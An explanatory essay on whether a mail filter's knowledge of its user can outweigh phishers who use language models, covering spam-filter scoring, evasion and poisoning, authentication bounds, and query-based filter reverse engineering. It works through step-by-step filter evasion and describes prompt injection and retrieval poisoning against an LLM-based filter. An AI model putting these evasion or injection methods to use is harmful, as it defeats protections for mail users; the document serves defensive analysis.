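# Does a defender's private knowledge of its user outweigh an attacker's language model?

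## Mail filters, adaptive senders and what each side knows

A mail filter is a program that decides whether to deliver each incoming message to the inbox, move it to the junk folder or refuse it. Some unwanted mail is spam, which is unsolicited bulk mail, mostly advertising. Some is phishing, which tricks the recipient into giving up a password, paying money or opening a harmful file. Senders of both kinds change their messages when a filter starts to catch them, a difficulty that most builders of classifiers do not face.

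Suppose a criminal emails a bookkeeper at a building firm, posing as a timber supplier and asking the firm to pay the supplier's next invoice into a new bank account. The criminal wrote the email with a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that can write and interpret prose. The criminal gave the model the supplier's website and the bookkeeper's page on a professional network, and asked for a polite note. Before the email reaches the bookkeeper, the firm's mail provider passes it to a second language model, which has access to four years of the bookkeeper's mail. That mail includes the supplier's earlier invoices, the name of the clerk who usually sends them and a thread from last week about a late delivery. The criminal has seen none of this mail, but can produce fifty versions of the note by lunchtime at almost no cost and needs only one to work.

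The bookkeeper and whoever runs the filter are the defender here, and the criminal is the attacker. The defender has an information advantage, meaning relevant knowledge that the other side cannot easily learn. In this case, it is private knowledge of a user's past mail, contacts, habits and current business. The attacker has generative flexibility, the ability to produce many fluent versions of a message that vary in wording, pretext or style but serve the same purpose. It is not obvious which of the two matters more.

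### How a filter scores a message

The classic statistical filter counts how often each word appears in old mail that its user has sorted into spam and legitimate mail. Graham (2002), a programmer whose writing inspired several early filters, gave the word "cash" as an example. If it occurs in 200 of 1,000 spams and in 3 of 500 legitimate emails, its spam probability is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.006), or 0.971. For a new message, Graham's program picks the fifteen words with probabilities furthest from 0.5, combines those probabilities by Bayes' rule and treats the message as spam if the result exceeds 0.9.

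The arithmetic is easier to follow as a sum. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, give the score of a "naive Bayes" filter, which treats the words of a message as independent of one another within each class of mail, as follows:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(wordᵢ | spam) / P(wordᵢ | legitimate)]

Each thing the filter checks is a feature, and the number it adds to the sum is its weight. Words that are more common in spam have positive weights, and words that are more common in legitimate mail have negative ones. If the sum exceeds a chosen threshold, the filter flags the message.

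With Graham's counts and natural logarithms, "cash" has a weight of +3.5. Suppose a colleague's surname appears in 50 of the 500 legitimate emails and 1 of the 1,000 spams, which gives it a weight of −4.6. The first term adds 0.7 because this mailbox receives twice as much spam as legitimate mail. A message with "cash" and nothing else of note scores 4.2, so a filter with a threshold of zero blocks it. Adding the surname lowers the score to −0.4, so the filter delivers the message. An outsider who knew the surname could add it to get spam through. Sender addresses, server names and links can also be features, and Lowd and Meek's filters, trained on mail from Hotmail users, had just under 290,000 features.

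A filter's false positive rate is the share of legitimate messages it wrongly flags, and its recall is the share of malicious messages it catches. Lowering the threshold, the score at which the filter flags a message, raises both, so recall means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) estimated that for most users losing a real email is about ten times as bad as receiving a spam, and he had his program count each occurrence of a word in legitimate email twice to bias it towards delivery.

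All of this still applies when a language model does the judging. The provider may ask the model for a yes or no, or for a degree of suspicion, but somebody has to decide how much suspicion is enough, and a tester can measure both rates.

The share of flagged messages that are malicious depends on the filter's recall r, its false positive rate f and the base rate b, which is the share of all incoming messages that are malicious. It equals rb / (rb + f(1 − b)). If one email in 10,000 is phishing, and a filter catches 99% of phishing but wrongly flags 1% of everything else, only about one flag in a hundred is correct. If the false positive rate falls to 1 in 100,000, about nine flags in ten are correct. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about intrusion detection, the monitoring of computer systems for break-ins, and also put the tolerable false alarm rate on the order of 1 in 100,000.

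Spear phishing, which is phishing written for one particular recipient, can be much rarer than one message in 10,000. Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2017) studied more than 370 million emails from one large enterprise. According to a summary of their paper, *Detecting credential spearphishing attacks in enterprise settings*, those emails included 19 spear phishing campaigns. At the false positive rate given in the summary, 0.004%, that much mail would produce about 14,800 false alarms. This is a problem for any detector that looks for departures from a user's past mail, since plenty of genuine mail is unusual too.

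### Evasion and poisoning

In evasion, the attacker changes a malicious message so that a trained filter lets it through. In poisoning, the attacker sends messages meant to corrupt the data from which the filter learns. Barreno (2008) called these Exploratory and Causative attacks, respectively, in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) adopted the terms "evasion" and "poisoning" in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

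An attacker can poison a filter to make it block legitimate mail, rather than to get spam delivered. In one of the attacks that Barreno describes, the attacker sends messages full of ordinary dictionary words. The filter retrains on them as spam and begins to count ordinary words against everyone's mail, until the user gives up and switches it off. In a narrower version that exploits private knowledge, an attacker who can guess the wording of one expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, sends spam full of those words beforehand so that the filter blocks the bid.

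Lowd and Meek call an attack passive if the sender guesses which words look innocent and gets no feedback from the filter. In an active attack, the sender submits test messages, called queries, and learns how the filter classifies each one.

An attacker can query a global filter more easily than a personal one. A global filter is one classifier trained on many users' mail and applied to all of them, so an attacker can open an account with the same provider and experiment there. A personal filter is trained on one user's own mail or given access to it, so the attacker's test account would have a different filter. The attacker can then only watch for signs from the victim's side, such as a bounced message, a remote image that loads, a click or a reply. Barreno recommends cutting off such channels where possible, but holds that nobody can remove them all.

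An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence under test. Last year's phishing emails are not an adaptive test of a new detector, because their senders were not trying to evade it. Vassilev and colleagues want every new defence tested against adaptive attacks, because researchers have repeatedly published defences that withstood weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones.

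### Who can know what

Each side can know, or fail to know, five things that bear on the outcome.

| What there is to know | Defender | Attacker | How the gap can narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter's design | Knows it | Often knows it or can guess it | Published papers, open-source code |
| Its parameters: weights, threshold, training mail, prompt | Knows them, or at least holds them | Usually does not | Queries, a substitute filter trained on similar mail, theft |
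| The user's private life | Knows the part that passes through the mailbox | Knows what is public or leaked | Research on the target, a data breach, a hijacked account |
| The attacker's aims | Infers them from the message and from earlier attacks | Knows them | Reports from other users, a look at the linked page |
| Which messages got through | Learns of a miss mainly when someone reports it | Learns of a success from a reply, a click or a payment | User reports for the defender, test accounts for the attacker |

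Defenders should not count on the first row. Barreno assumes throughout that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, and Graham thought anyone proposing a filter should be able to explain how it would perform against spammers who knew exactly how it worked.

Parameters and private facts make better secrets. Barreno asks whether a hidden fact could make the attacker's task prohibitively hard, as a secret key does for a cipher. It probably protects a filter less well than a key protects a cipher. A key is a random string that its owner can replace after a leak, whereas the bookkeeper's dealings with the timber supplier are also in the supplier's records, and the bookkeeper cannot replace them. Cryptographers can also prove some schemes secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues note that there are no information-theoretic security proofs for the widely used machine learning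 methods. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Virus Bulletin, 2006) sets a more modest standard. It counts a word as trustworthy evidence only if an attacker is unlikely to guess that it belongs to the user's vocabulary, which rules out common words for every user.

The defender's private knowledge of its user is also less complete and less secure than it sounds. If the bookkeeper and the supplier agreed on something by telephone, the mailbox holds no record of it. An attacker who compromises an account gets the owner's correspondence as well as the trust of the owner's colleagues. Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019) studied phishing sent from such accounts inside the victim's own organisation in *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*. A filter that has learned from private mail also becomes a target. Barreno's example is a hospital's spam filter, whose internal state may encode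 medical information.

Neither side can see the last row clearly. An attacker who gets no reply cannot tell whether the filter blocked the message or the recipient ignored it. A lack of complaints is also ambiguous for the defender, since the filter may have caught everything or the victims may not have noticed yet.

### What language models change

Language models make it easier for attackers to rewrite phishing messages and research their targets. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 56 studies of phishing written by language models and sorted the methods by what the attacker controls. One group rewrites an existing phishing message to make it harder to detect while preserving its intent, in some cases over several rounds. Another gives the model information about the target, either public material about an organisation or a retrieved profile of a person, and has it build the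 pretext around that. Rewriting weakens filters that depend on wording, but research on the target matters more here because it reduces the defender's information advantage.

However, an attacker cannot rewrite everything in a message. Chen and colleagues distinguish the deceptive pretext, the requested action and the persuasive cues from what they call actionable artifacts, such as links. A model can vary the story endlessly, but to earn anything the attacker must at some point include a fraudulent account number, a link or at least an invitation to reply.

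A defender's language model can use the meaning of an email, where a counting filter only gives weights to words such as "invoice" and "bank". It can detect that the sender wants to change the payment details and compare this with the supplier's earlier messages, if it has them. Retrieval supplies them by fetching relevant stored documents, here the user's past mail, and adding them to the model's prompt, the text it works on. The model can then use a fact that appears in only one email. Graham's program ignored any word it had seen only a few times, so last week's thread about a late delivery would have had little effect on its result. The facts need not be private. *PiMRef* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a spear-phishing detector built around a knowledge base of invariants, facts that stay the same while the wording of attacks changes.

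Using a language model to read emails for meaning also exposes the defender to prompt injection. The model receives instructions and data through the same channel, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, so an attacker can put text in an email that the model treats as an instruction. Older filters didn't have this weakness because they counted words and didn't follow instructions. Retrieval increases the risk because any stranger can add text to a mailbox by sending an email. An attacker might send a few harmless emails in the name of a new accounts clerk, wait a month, and then request a payment. The history retrieved to check that request would then include the attacker's own emails.

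### Knowing more and winning

The defender in the example knows far more about the bookkeeper than the attacker does, but private knowledge helps to sort mail only if genuine mail reflects it and forged mail does not.

The bookkeeper's medical history may be in the mailbox and unknown to the attacker, but genuine suppliers never mention it, so its absence from an invoice does not help the defender spot a forgery. Genuine mail often names the firm's current building project, but that name may also be posted outside the site, in which case forged mail can include it too. The supplier's usual account number is more useful to the defender because genuine invoices carry it, and the attacker cannot use it, even after learning it, without sending the money to the supplier.

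Genuine mail from strangers is harder to recognize, because a new customer knows none of the bookkeeper's private business. A filter that treats the lack of private detail as suspicious will flag new customers, but ignoring it lets an attacker pose as one. Even a new address is weak evidence, since, as Graham observed, old friends sometimes write from new addresses. An attacker may therefore only need to find a kind of message that people send without knowing the user's secrets.

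A defender can also stop an attack without knowing anything about the user. A provider that has seen the same fraudulent link in a thousand other mailboxes can block it in this one. Barreno suggested that knowledge of the individual user might work best against attacks aimed at one person, and knowledge pooled across users against indiscriminate attacks, but conceded that the evidence at the time did not settle the question.

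Evidence gathered since then comes from quite different kinds of study. Laboratory attacks on filters can measure how many added words or queries evasion takes, but the experimenter decides in advance what the attacker knows. Comparing filters with and without a user's own mail shows how much that mail helps, usually against spammers who were not adapting to it. Archives of company mail show how regular each person's correspondence is, and so how far an impostor might stand out, although the impostors in such studies are often simulated. Field experiments, which send people phishing messages to see whether they click, measure persuasion but reveal little about filtering if the researchers arranged for the messages to arrive. Benchmarks of language-model detectors allow controlled comparison under attack, but typically contain a far higher proportion of phishing than any real inbox. Records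 from deployed systems reflect real attackers and base rates, but they undercount attacks that nobody noticed.

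## Theory: how private knowledge could separate genuine mail from forged mail

Graham based his case for personal filters on two observations about vocabulary. Spammers used so little of the language that the ordinary word "describe" appeared in none of the 4,000 spams he had collected. Each user's legitimate mail also had its own characteristic vocabulary. A lot of Graham's mail mentioned Lisp, a programming language, and no spam had yet, which made the word "effectively a kind of password" for writing to him. He had once listed such words by hand, along with his zip code, which let receipts from online shops through the filter. The statistical filter found the same words automatically, as well as others he hadn't thought of.

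Graham (2002) argued in *Will Filters Kill Spam?* that to get past the filter, spammers can use fewer incriminating words or more innocent ones. Adding neutral words such as "onion" does not help, because the filter scores only the fifteen most telling words. The added words must be unusually common in the recipient's legitimate mail, such as friends' names and terms from work. These words differ from person to person, and Graham thought spammers had no way to discover them.

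### Words that work as passwords

Graham's program combines the fifteen word probabilities as follows:

P(spam) = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / [p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)]

The rule is easier to follow as odds. Each word multiplies the odds of spam by p / (1 − p). A neutral word at 0.5 changes nothing, a word at 0.97 multiplies the odds by about 32, and a word at 0.01, the lowest value the program allows, divides them by 99. The 0.9 cutoff corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. One example is a spam with four words at 0.97, about as strong a sign of spam as "cash", plus added words that are private to the recipient, each at 0.01. All its other words are neutral.

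| Private words added | Odds of spam | Probability of spam | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,090,000 to 1 | 0.999999 | Blocked |
| 1 | about 11,000 to 1 | 0.9999 | Blocked |
| 2 | about 112 to 1 | 0.99 | Blocked |
| 3 | about 1.1 to 1 | 0.53 | Delivered |

The spammer needs three correct guesses, but wrong guesses do not hurt the spammer because the program gives a word it has never seen a probability of 0.4, which is slightly innocent. If nine such words fill the remaining places, two correct guesses are enough. A spammer can therefore put a few hundred guesses into one message, a tactic that Lowd and Meek later measured.

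One spam got past Graham's own filter by luck. It contained "perl", "python", "tcl", "scripting" and a friend's surname, each of which had a spam probability of 0.01 in his filter. Graham said the filter of someone who didn't specialize in programming languages would probably have caught it. He was right, and this supports his argument for personal filters. But the message seems to have advertised web hosting, and anyone selling web hosting to programmers will use programmers' words without trying to guess which words would get past a particular person's filter.

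The password also stops working once spammers know it, and Graham had published his. Suppose "Lisp" occurs in 10% of his legitimate mail and spammers start putting it into 5% of their spam. After retraining, with legitimate occurrences counted double as in Graham's program, the word's spam probability rises from 0.01 to 0.2. It now divides the odds of spam by 4 instead of 99, so mail from genuine Lisp programmers loses most of its protection.

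*Spam Filtering's Last Stand, Part Two*, the sequel to an early reply to Graham, makes the more basic objection that private words mainly save legitimate mail from being blocked and do nothing to catch spam that doesn't stand out. Graham's formula supports this, because a message with no incriminating words and no private ones scores 0.5 and gets through. In effect, only mail that already looks like spam needs private words, and a forged invoice in ordinary business language can get through without them. To use private knowledge against that invoice, a filter would have to count missing or contradictory details as evidence of forgery, which Graham's filter did not do.

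### The limit on any filter

Graham wrote that to beat a Bayesian filter, spammers would have to make their mail indistinguishable from the recipient's ordinary mail. The total variation distance (TV) between genuine and forged mail measures how far they are from doing so. It is the largest difference, over all sets of messages, between the probability that a genuine message is in the set and the probability that a forged one is. TV is 0 if every possible message is as probable among forged mail as among genuine mail, and 1 if no message can occur in both.

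A filter flags some set of messages, and its recall and false positive rate are the probabilities of that set on the two lists. Hence

recall − false positive rate ≤ TV

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) applies this inequality to detecting machine-written student essays, but the inequality holds for any two kinds of message. If the distance is 0.3 and the filter may wrongly flag 1% of genuine mail, it can catch at most 31% of forgeries. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) expresses the same limit as an error rate. When half the messages are forged, even the best possible filter misclassifies (1 − TV)/2 of all messages, which is 35% at a distance of 0.3.

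*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) constructs a case in which a detector reaches the corresponding limit for machine-written text. In that case, a share of the machine's output equal to TV consists of texts that no human would ever produce. In mail, the equivalent would be 30% of forgeries containing something that genuine mail never contains, so that a filter could flag those forgeries and nothing else. A filter can catch far fewer forgeries at the same distance. Suppose 65% of forgeries and 35% of genuine messages sound urgent, and they differ in no other way. The distance is again 0.3, but a filter with a 1% false positive rate can flag only one in 35 urgent messages, so it catches less than 2% of forgeries. At the low false positive rates that mail requires, a weak tendency is almost useless to a filter, but a fact that is practically never wrong in genuine mail, such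 as a supplier's account number, is very useful.

The filter can use private knowledge if it observes more than the message itself. Schnell notes that the distance between genuine and forged mail depends on what the filter observes, and that adding to an observation cannot make the best classifier worse. A user's mail history is one such addition. Suppose a language model imitates supplier invoices so well that the distance between genuine and forged ones is zero when the filter sees only their text. If the filter also sees the bookkeeper's past mail, the distance may still be large, because genuine invoices agree with that history, while forged ones agree with it only by luck, since fluent writing doesn't supply facts the attacker lacks.

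Garland studies how detection suffers when a university must judge each essay without knowing how that student normally writes. If no student may face more than a 1% risk of a false accusation, and the student whose prose is closest to machine output is at a distance of 0.05 from it, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine-written essays. One remedy Garland lists is building a profile of each student from several pieces of work. A global mail filter that applies one rule to everybody has a similar problem. Some bookkeepers receive genuine changes of bank details every week, and sparing them false alarms limits what the filter can block for everyone else. A personal filter can apply a different rule in each mailbox.

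Collecting more messages from the same source also increases the distance. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the distance between two sets of independent samples approaches 1 exponentially as the sets grow. Reliable detection takes on the order of 1/TV² samples, or about eleven when the distance TV is 0.3, ignoring constant factors. A large provider that can trace many messages to one campaign may have enough, but the bookkeeper's filter may have only one email.

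### Shared context as a key

If genuine messages match the user's history and forged ones do not, the history works somewhat like a cryptographic key, and cryptographers have worked out how much protection a key can give. *Authentication Theory/Coding Theory* (Simmons, 1985) considers a sender and a receiver who share a secret, and an opponent who knows everything about their system except that secret. The secret selects one of many encoding rules, each of which accepts only some messages. In a small example with four rules and four messages, each rule accepts two messages, and an opponent who has not seen any messages gets a forgery accepted half the time.

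Simmons derived a general bound on the opponent's success. In the form given by Maurer (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Cryptography*, an impostor who plays as well as possible succeeds with probability

P(success) ≥ 2^(−I)

where I is the mutual information between a genuine message and the key: the number of bits by which seeing the message reduces uncertainty about the key.

Maurer (2000), in *Authentication theory and hypothesis testing*, treated the receiver's task as a statistical test of whether the legitimate sender or the opponent wrote the message. Laur (2009), in *Message Authentication*, gives a short proof along these lines. The impostor picks a key at random and writes what a real sender with that key would have sent. The message depends on the true key in genuine mail but is independent of it in the impostor's mail, and I measures how much these two cases differ. A receiver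 who never rejects genuine mail must accept any message that is possible under the true key, and the impostor's message will be one of those with probability at least 2^(−I). A criminal who asks a language model for a plausible supplier's invoice is doing much the same thing, because the model invents a history and writes a message to fit it.

Suppose a genuine invoice names the supplier's clerk and mentions a recent problem with a delivery. To an outsider, 32 names and 32 problems are equally likely. Each detail then carries 5 bits and the invoice carries 10, so an impostor's best chance is at least 2^(−10), or 1 in 1,024. If the filter may reject 1% of genuine mail, a similar calculation gives an only slightly lower minimum, about 1 in 1,160.

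Those are the odds for one message. An attacker who sends the bookkeeper fifty different combinations has about a 5% chance of success if the filter judges each message separately, and one who writes once to each of a thousand similar firms can expect about one success. *Authentication With a Guessing Adversary* (Naghibi, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2015) studies how many guesses an impostor needs on average, including when the impostor has side information related to the secret. With 1,024 equally likely answers, the average is a little over 512. If the supplier's website names the clerk, the average falls to 16 or 17. A language model makes each guess easier to write, but research on the target reduces the number of guesses.

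Applying the bound to mail is an illustration, not a theorem about mail filters, because nobody draws the bookkeeper's history at random or knows how many bits it holds, and suppliers don't choose their words to prove who they are. The bound is also only a minimum for an impostor's chance of success, which may be far higher. Suppose half of all genuine messages carry 20 bits of private context and the other half carry none. The average is still 10 bits, but an attacker who writes the second kind of message always succeeds, because the filter has to accept those. In Simmons's theory the sender and receiver can design the code to avoid this weakness, but ordinary correspondents don't design a code.

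Using the key in a message also reveals information about it. *Authentication Over Noisy Channels* (Lai et al., 2009) describes the trade-off. A message that carries a lot of information about the key is hard to forge for an opponent who has seen no earlier messages, but it leaves an opponent who intercepts it less uncertain about the key. By Maurer's figures, a 10-bit key that must withstand both kinds of attack leaves the opponent at least a 1 in 32 chance of success. If the parties use the same key for four messages, the chance is at least 1 in 4. But correspondents gain new shared facts with every order and delay, and these recent facts should protect better than old ones that have appeared in dozens of emails.

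### Public and stolen context

The argument works only if the attacker doesn't know the user's context, but some of that context was never secret. *Spam Filtering's Last Stand, Part Two* points out that the recipient's own name is the easiest guess, and someone who has tracked the recipient online can guess more. In Graham's published word list, "paul" has a spam probability of 0.027 and "graham" 0.015. Together they divide the odds of spam by about 2,400, which more than cancels two words at 0.97. A filter will give the name less weight once enough spam uses it, but it can't do the same for every fact on a company's website without penalizing mail from customers who have read the site. Field experiments have since tested how much of this material a language model can find on its own.

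Theft gives the attacker facts that research would not turn up. *Optimal Strategies Against Generative Attacks* (Mor, Peterfreund and colleagues, 2020) models such theft as a game. A system holds k samples from a person, such as photographs. An impostor has obtained m other samples from the same person, and anyone who claims to be that person must present n. If m is at least n, the impostor can present stolen samples, and the system does no better than chance. If n is larger than m, the impostor has to make some up. In the case that Mor and colleagues solved exactly, with normally distributed samples, the system can then do better than chance even if m is larger than k.

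In the game, having more data than the thief helps the defender less than demanding more data than the thief took. The defender must also expect a thief who can generate the missing data. Mor and colleagues tested a leading face verification system by requiring five images from impostors who had one leaked image. Its accuracy was 99.8% when the impostors presented photographs of someone else, but 52.6% when a model trained for the attack generated the images. A system they had trained against such a model scored 82.2%.

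An email filter can't require a message to contain many private facts, because a genuine invoice may mention only two or three facts about past dealings. One stolen thread may contain all of them. Email does give the defender one advantage that the game doesn't. The stolen thread is usually in the bookkeeper's mailbox too, so a filter can detect a verbatim copy. But the facts in the thread are true, so the filter can't reject a message because of them.

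### First contact

For private context to help the filter, genuine senders must also display it. A homeowner writing to the building firm for the first time has none, and neither does a criminal posing as such a homeowner. Neither message depends on the bookkeeper's private history, so giving the filter that history does not make the two easier to tell apart. The filter can use only the difference in their text, which a good enough language model can bring close to zero.

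Graham once expected mail from strangers to be the easier kind to filter, because convention limits what people say in a first message. But those conventions are public, and language models have learned them from ordinary writing.

Cryptography has a similar problem. Maurer explains that two parties who start with no shared secret cannot create one over a public channel if it must withstand an adversary with unlimited computing power. If the adversary can also insert messages, the parties cannot agree on a key when the adversary can simulate what one of them knows. At first contact, the attacker can simulate the stranger. Practical systems get around the first limit by relying on problems that are hard to compute. A digital signature can show that an email came from a particular domain, but a criminal can register a domain and sign mail from it.

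The damage depends on how much genuine mail comes from strangers. Suppose it is 5%, and the filter may wrongly flag 1% of all genuine mail. Even if all the genuine mail it flags comes from strangers, it can flag only a fifth of their messages. If forged first messages look the same as genuine ones, it therefore catches only a fifth of the forgeries. With a limit of 0.1% on wrongly flagged mail, it catches 2%. The total variation limit would permit a recall of up to 96% in the first case, because the forgeries may resemble only the 5% of genuine mail that the attacker chose to imitate.

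But an attacker who poses as a stranger can't plausibly ask the bookkeeper to pay the timber supplier's invoice into a new account. The attacker has to make requests that strangers do make, such as asking the firm to open some drawings or reply with a quotation, or else start a correspondence and wait. A defender with a good record of existing relationships can therefore rule out some of the most profitable requests, even though it can't tell an honest stranger from a dishonest one.

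The defender can also ask for more evidence. Schnell contrasts inspecting a finished text with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator questions an unseen respondent and chooses each question based on earlier answers. Being able to ask questions can't make the best possible test worse, and may make it much better. Before changing a supplier's account number, the bookkeeper can telephone the number on an old invoice, which an impostor is unlikely to answer. Emailing a new customer to ask about the project is less useful, because a language model can answer that too. A question helps only if honest people can respond in a way that dishonest ones can't, such as by meeting the builder at the house.

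### The cost of a weak pitch

Graham thought filters could be useful without being unbeatable. To get a spam through, he argued, the spammer would have to remove everything exciting from it, leaving a bland sentence and a link with little of the original appeal. He thought this would hurt some trades more than others. Nobody can sell a mortgage without words like "mortgage" and "borrow", but some spam for dating sites was already statistically similar to a letter from a real person. He left open how many people would respond to the bland messages.

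Filtering could make spam unprofitable because so few recipients responded. Graham put response rates as low as 15 per million, and cited a spammer who charged $22,000 to mail 250 million addresses. Those figures imply 3,750 responses at about $6 each. If filters block 99% of the messages, each response costs nearly $600, too much for most of the advertised products to be profitable.

*Spam Filtering's Last Stand* drew the opposite conclusion from the same pressure. It predicted that spammers would run their own filters and rewrite each message until it passed, ending up with mail such as "Re: Re: the proposal", followed by a businesslike sentence and a link. People would open this mail because they could no longer recognize spam from the subject line, and Bayesian filters would stop working within a year of wide deployment. Early evidence favoured Graham. About a year after his first essay,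 Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that spammers were trying both more innocent words and fewer incriminating ones, and that his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam. That result came from one programmer's mailbox, and the spammers had no language models.

Fluent generation removes much of the disadvantage that Graham expected spammers to face. He expected a pitch that evaded filters to be weak, because advertising needed the words that gave it away. Invoice fraud has never needed such words. "Please note our new bank details" uses ordinary business words and persuades because of who seems to have written it. Skilled fraudsters could always write such notes by hand, but a language model lets them write thousands, each with its own pretext.

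The attacker's model can't remove the request, but the attacker can open with a harmless question and make the request three emails later. Writing the replies used to take a person's time for every victim who answered, and now a model can do it. The longer exchange still gives the recipient more chances to become suspicious, so some of the burden Graham described remains. Only experiments with real recipients can show how much.

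Targeted fraud can also stay profitable at a much higher cost per message than advertising. Suppose a personalized message costs one cent and a successful fraud brings in $10,000. The attacker breaks even at one success per million messages sent. If the filter blocks 99.5% of the messages, the attacker needs 200 successes per million delivered to break even. That is well above the 15 responses per million that Graham gave for spam, but far below his figure of 3,000 per million for printed catalogues.

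## Theory: evasion as a game and the cost of learning a filter by testing it

The break-even figures for invoice fraud treated the filter's success rate as fixed. In practice, a sender who studies the filter can lower that rate, and the filter's operator can prepare for this. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled the contest as a game between a naive Bayes spam filter and a spammer, each with its own costs and payoffs.

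### The cheapest disguise and the filter's best reply

In the spam version of the game, the filter gains one point for each message it classifies correctly and loses one for each spam it delivers. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on the experiment, for each legitimate message it blocks. With a penalty of 10, the filter should block a message only if it is more than (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5 times as likely to be spam as not. With a penalty of 1,000, that threshold rises to about 500. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam that gets through and loses points for every change to it, such as one point per added word.

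The spammer knows the filter's weights and looks for the cheapest set of changes that lowers the score enough:

minimize Σ (cost of each change), subject to Σ (fall in score from each change) ≥ gap

The gap is how far the original message exceeds the threshold. If every disguise would lose the spammer more than 20 points, the spammer sends the message unchanged.

In response, the filter adds up, for each incoming message, the probabilities of all the original spams that the spammer would have turned into that message. Suppose a mailbox receives 40 spams and one legitimate message a month that contain "cash" but not a colleague's surname, and two legitimate messages that contain both. An ordinary filter blocks messages with "cash" alone and delivers those with both words, so the spammer adds the surname to all 40 spams. A filter that accounts for this change calculates that 40 spams and two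 legitimate messages will contain both words, and blocks all 42. It calculates that only the one legitimate message will contain "cash" alone, and delivers it.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to it. With a penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail, the two filters let through the following numbers of spam messages.

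| What the spammer does | Ordinary filter | Filter that anticipates the spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Adds up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When the spammer added words, the anticipating filter blocked no legitimate mail, while the ordinary filter blocked two legitimate messages. This is because, as in the example, a message that looks like undisguised spam is probably genuine if every competent spammer uses a disguise. When both sides kept adapting, neither settled on a fixed strategy. Words the spammer added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and they began to look innocent again.

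All of this assumes that each side knows the other's costs and payoffs and that the spammer knows the filter's weights. Dalvi and colleagues thought this unlikely in practice, though they expected each side to be able to make a rough guess. The assumption rules out an information advantage, because a spammer who can read the weights can see the colleague's surname among them, and private words then give no protection. The assumption also helps the filter, which can predict the spammer's exact disguise. The filter would probably recover less well against a spammer who chose at random among thousands of disguises with nearly the same cost.

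*SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) examines whether a defender can infer what an attacker knows, what it can do and what it wants from its attacks. It proves that, against a linear model, an observed attack doesn't identify the attacker, because whatever any two of these are, some choice of the third produces the same attack. Exact identification may not matter much, though, since defences built on the inferred attackers gained about 90–100% of the robustness that the true attacker's details would have given. But the defender in the paper sees each original input as well as the altered one, whereas a mail filter never sees the spammer's undisguised draft.

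### Learning a filter from its verdicts

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can submit any other message for a verdict. Each message x has a cost, which grows with its distance from xᵃ, the message the attacker would most like to send:

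cost(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i and aᵢ is the cost of changing it by one unit. The attacker wants a passing message whose cost is at most k times the minimum. Lowd and Meek call a filter "ACRE k-learnable" if some method always finds such a message with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the size of the problem's description. ACRE stands for adversarial classifier reverse engineering.

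Linear filters with continuous features are easy to evade. One feature lowers the score most per unit of cost, so the minimum-cost disguise changes only that feature. To find it, the attacker changes the blocked message's features one at a time to match the passing message, until the verdict flips. Starting from the resulting message, which is close to the boundary, the attacker then varies each of the other features until the verdict flips again, which shows how much weight each one has. The method finds a disguise that costs at most 1 + ε times the minimum, for any ε > 0 the attacker chooses.

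Most features of mail are Boolean, because a word is either present or absent. An attacker therefore can't move a message gradually towards the filter's boundary, and working out whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. Yet Lowd and Meek prove that if all changes count equally, the attacker can still find a passing message that differs from the desired spam by at most twice the minimum number of changes. The search starts from a message that already passes and makes it more like the spam by undoing unnecessary changes and replacing two changes with one wherever the result still passes.

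The message from the earlier example contains "cash" and scores 4.2 against a threshold of zero. The attacker also has an ordinary office email containing "Thursday" (−1.0), "regards" (−0.8), "attached" (−1.2) and "minutes" (−1.4). The attacker's list also includes "project" (−2.5) and "agenda" (−1.8). The attacker sees only the verdicts, not the weights or scores.

| Test | Score | Verdict | What the attacker does |
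|---|---|---|---|
| The office email, without "cash" | −3.7 | Passes | Starts here |
| Put "cash" back | −0.2 | Passes | Keeps "cash" |
| Remove "regards" | 0.6 | Blocked | Restores it; removing any other added word fails too |
| Swap "Thursday" and "regards" for "project" | −0.9 | Passes | Keeps the swap |
| Swap "attached" and "minutes" for "agenda" | −0.1 | Passes | Keeps the swap |

The spam now needs only two extra words to pass the filter, and the filter blocks it if the attacker removes either. The colleague's surname, with a weight of −4.6, would have been enough by itself, but an attacker who doesn't know the surname can't test it.

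Lowd and Meek ran an optimized version of this search against two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The filters were naive Bayes and a maximum entropy model, which learn their weights differently. Each combination of filter and word list had 1,000 runs.

| Filter and word list | Median changes | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
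| Naive Bayes, 1,000 common words | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy, 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy, 1,000 common words | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

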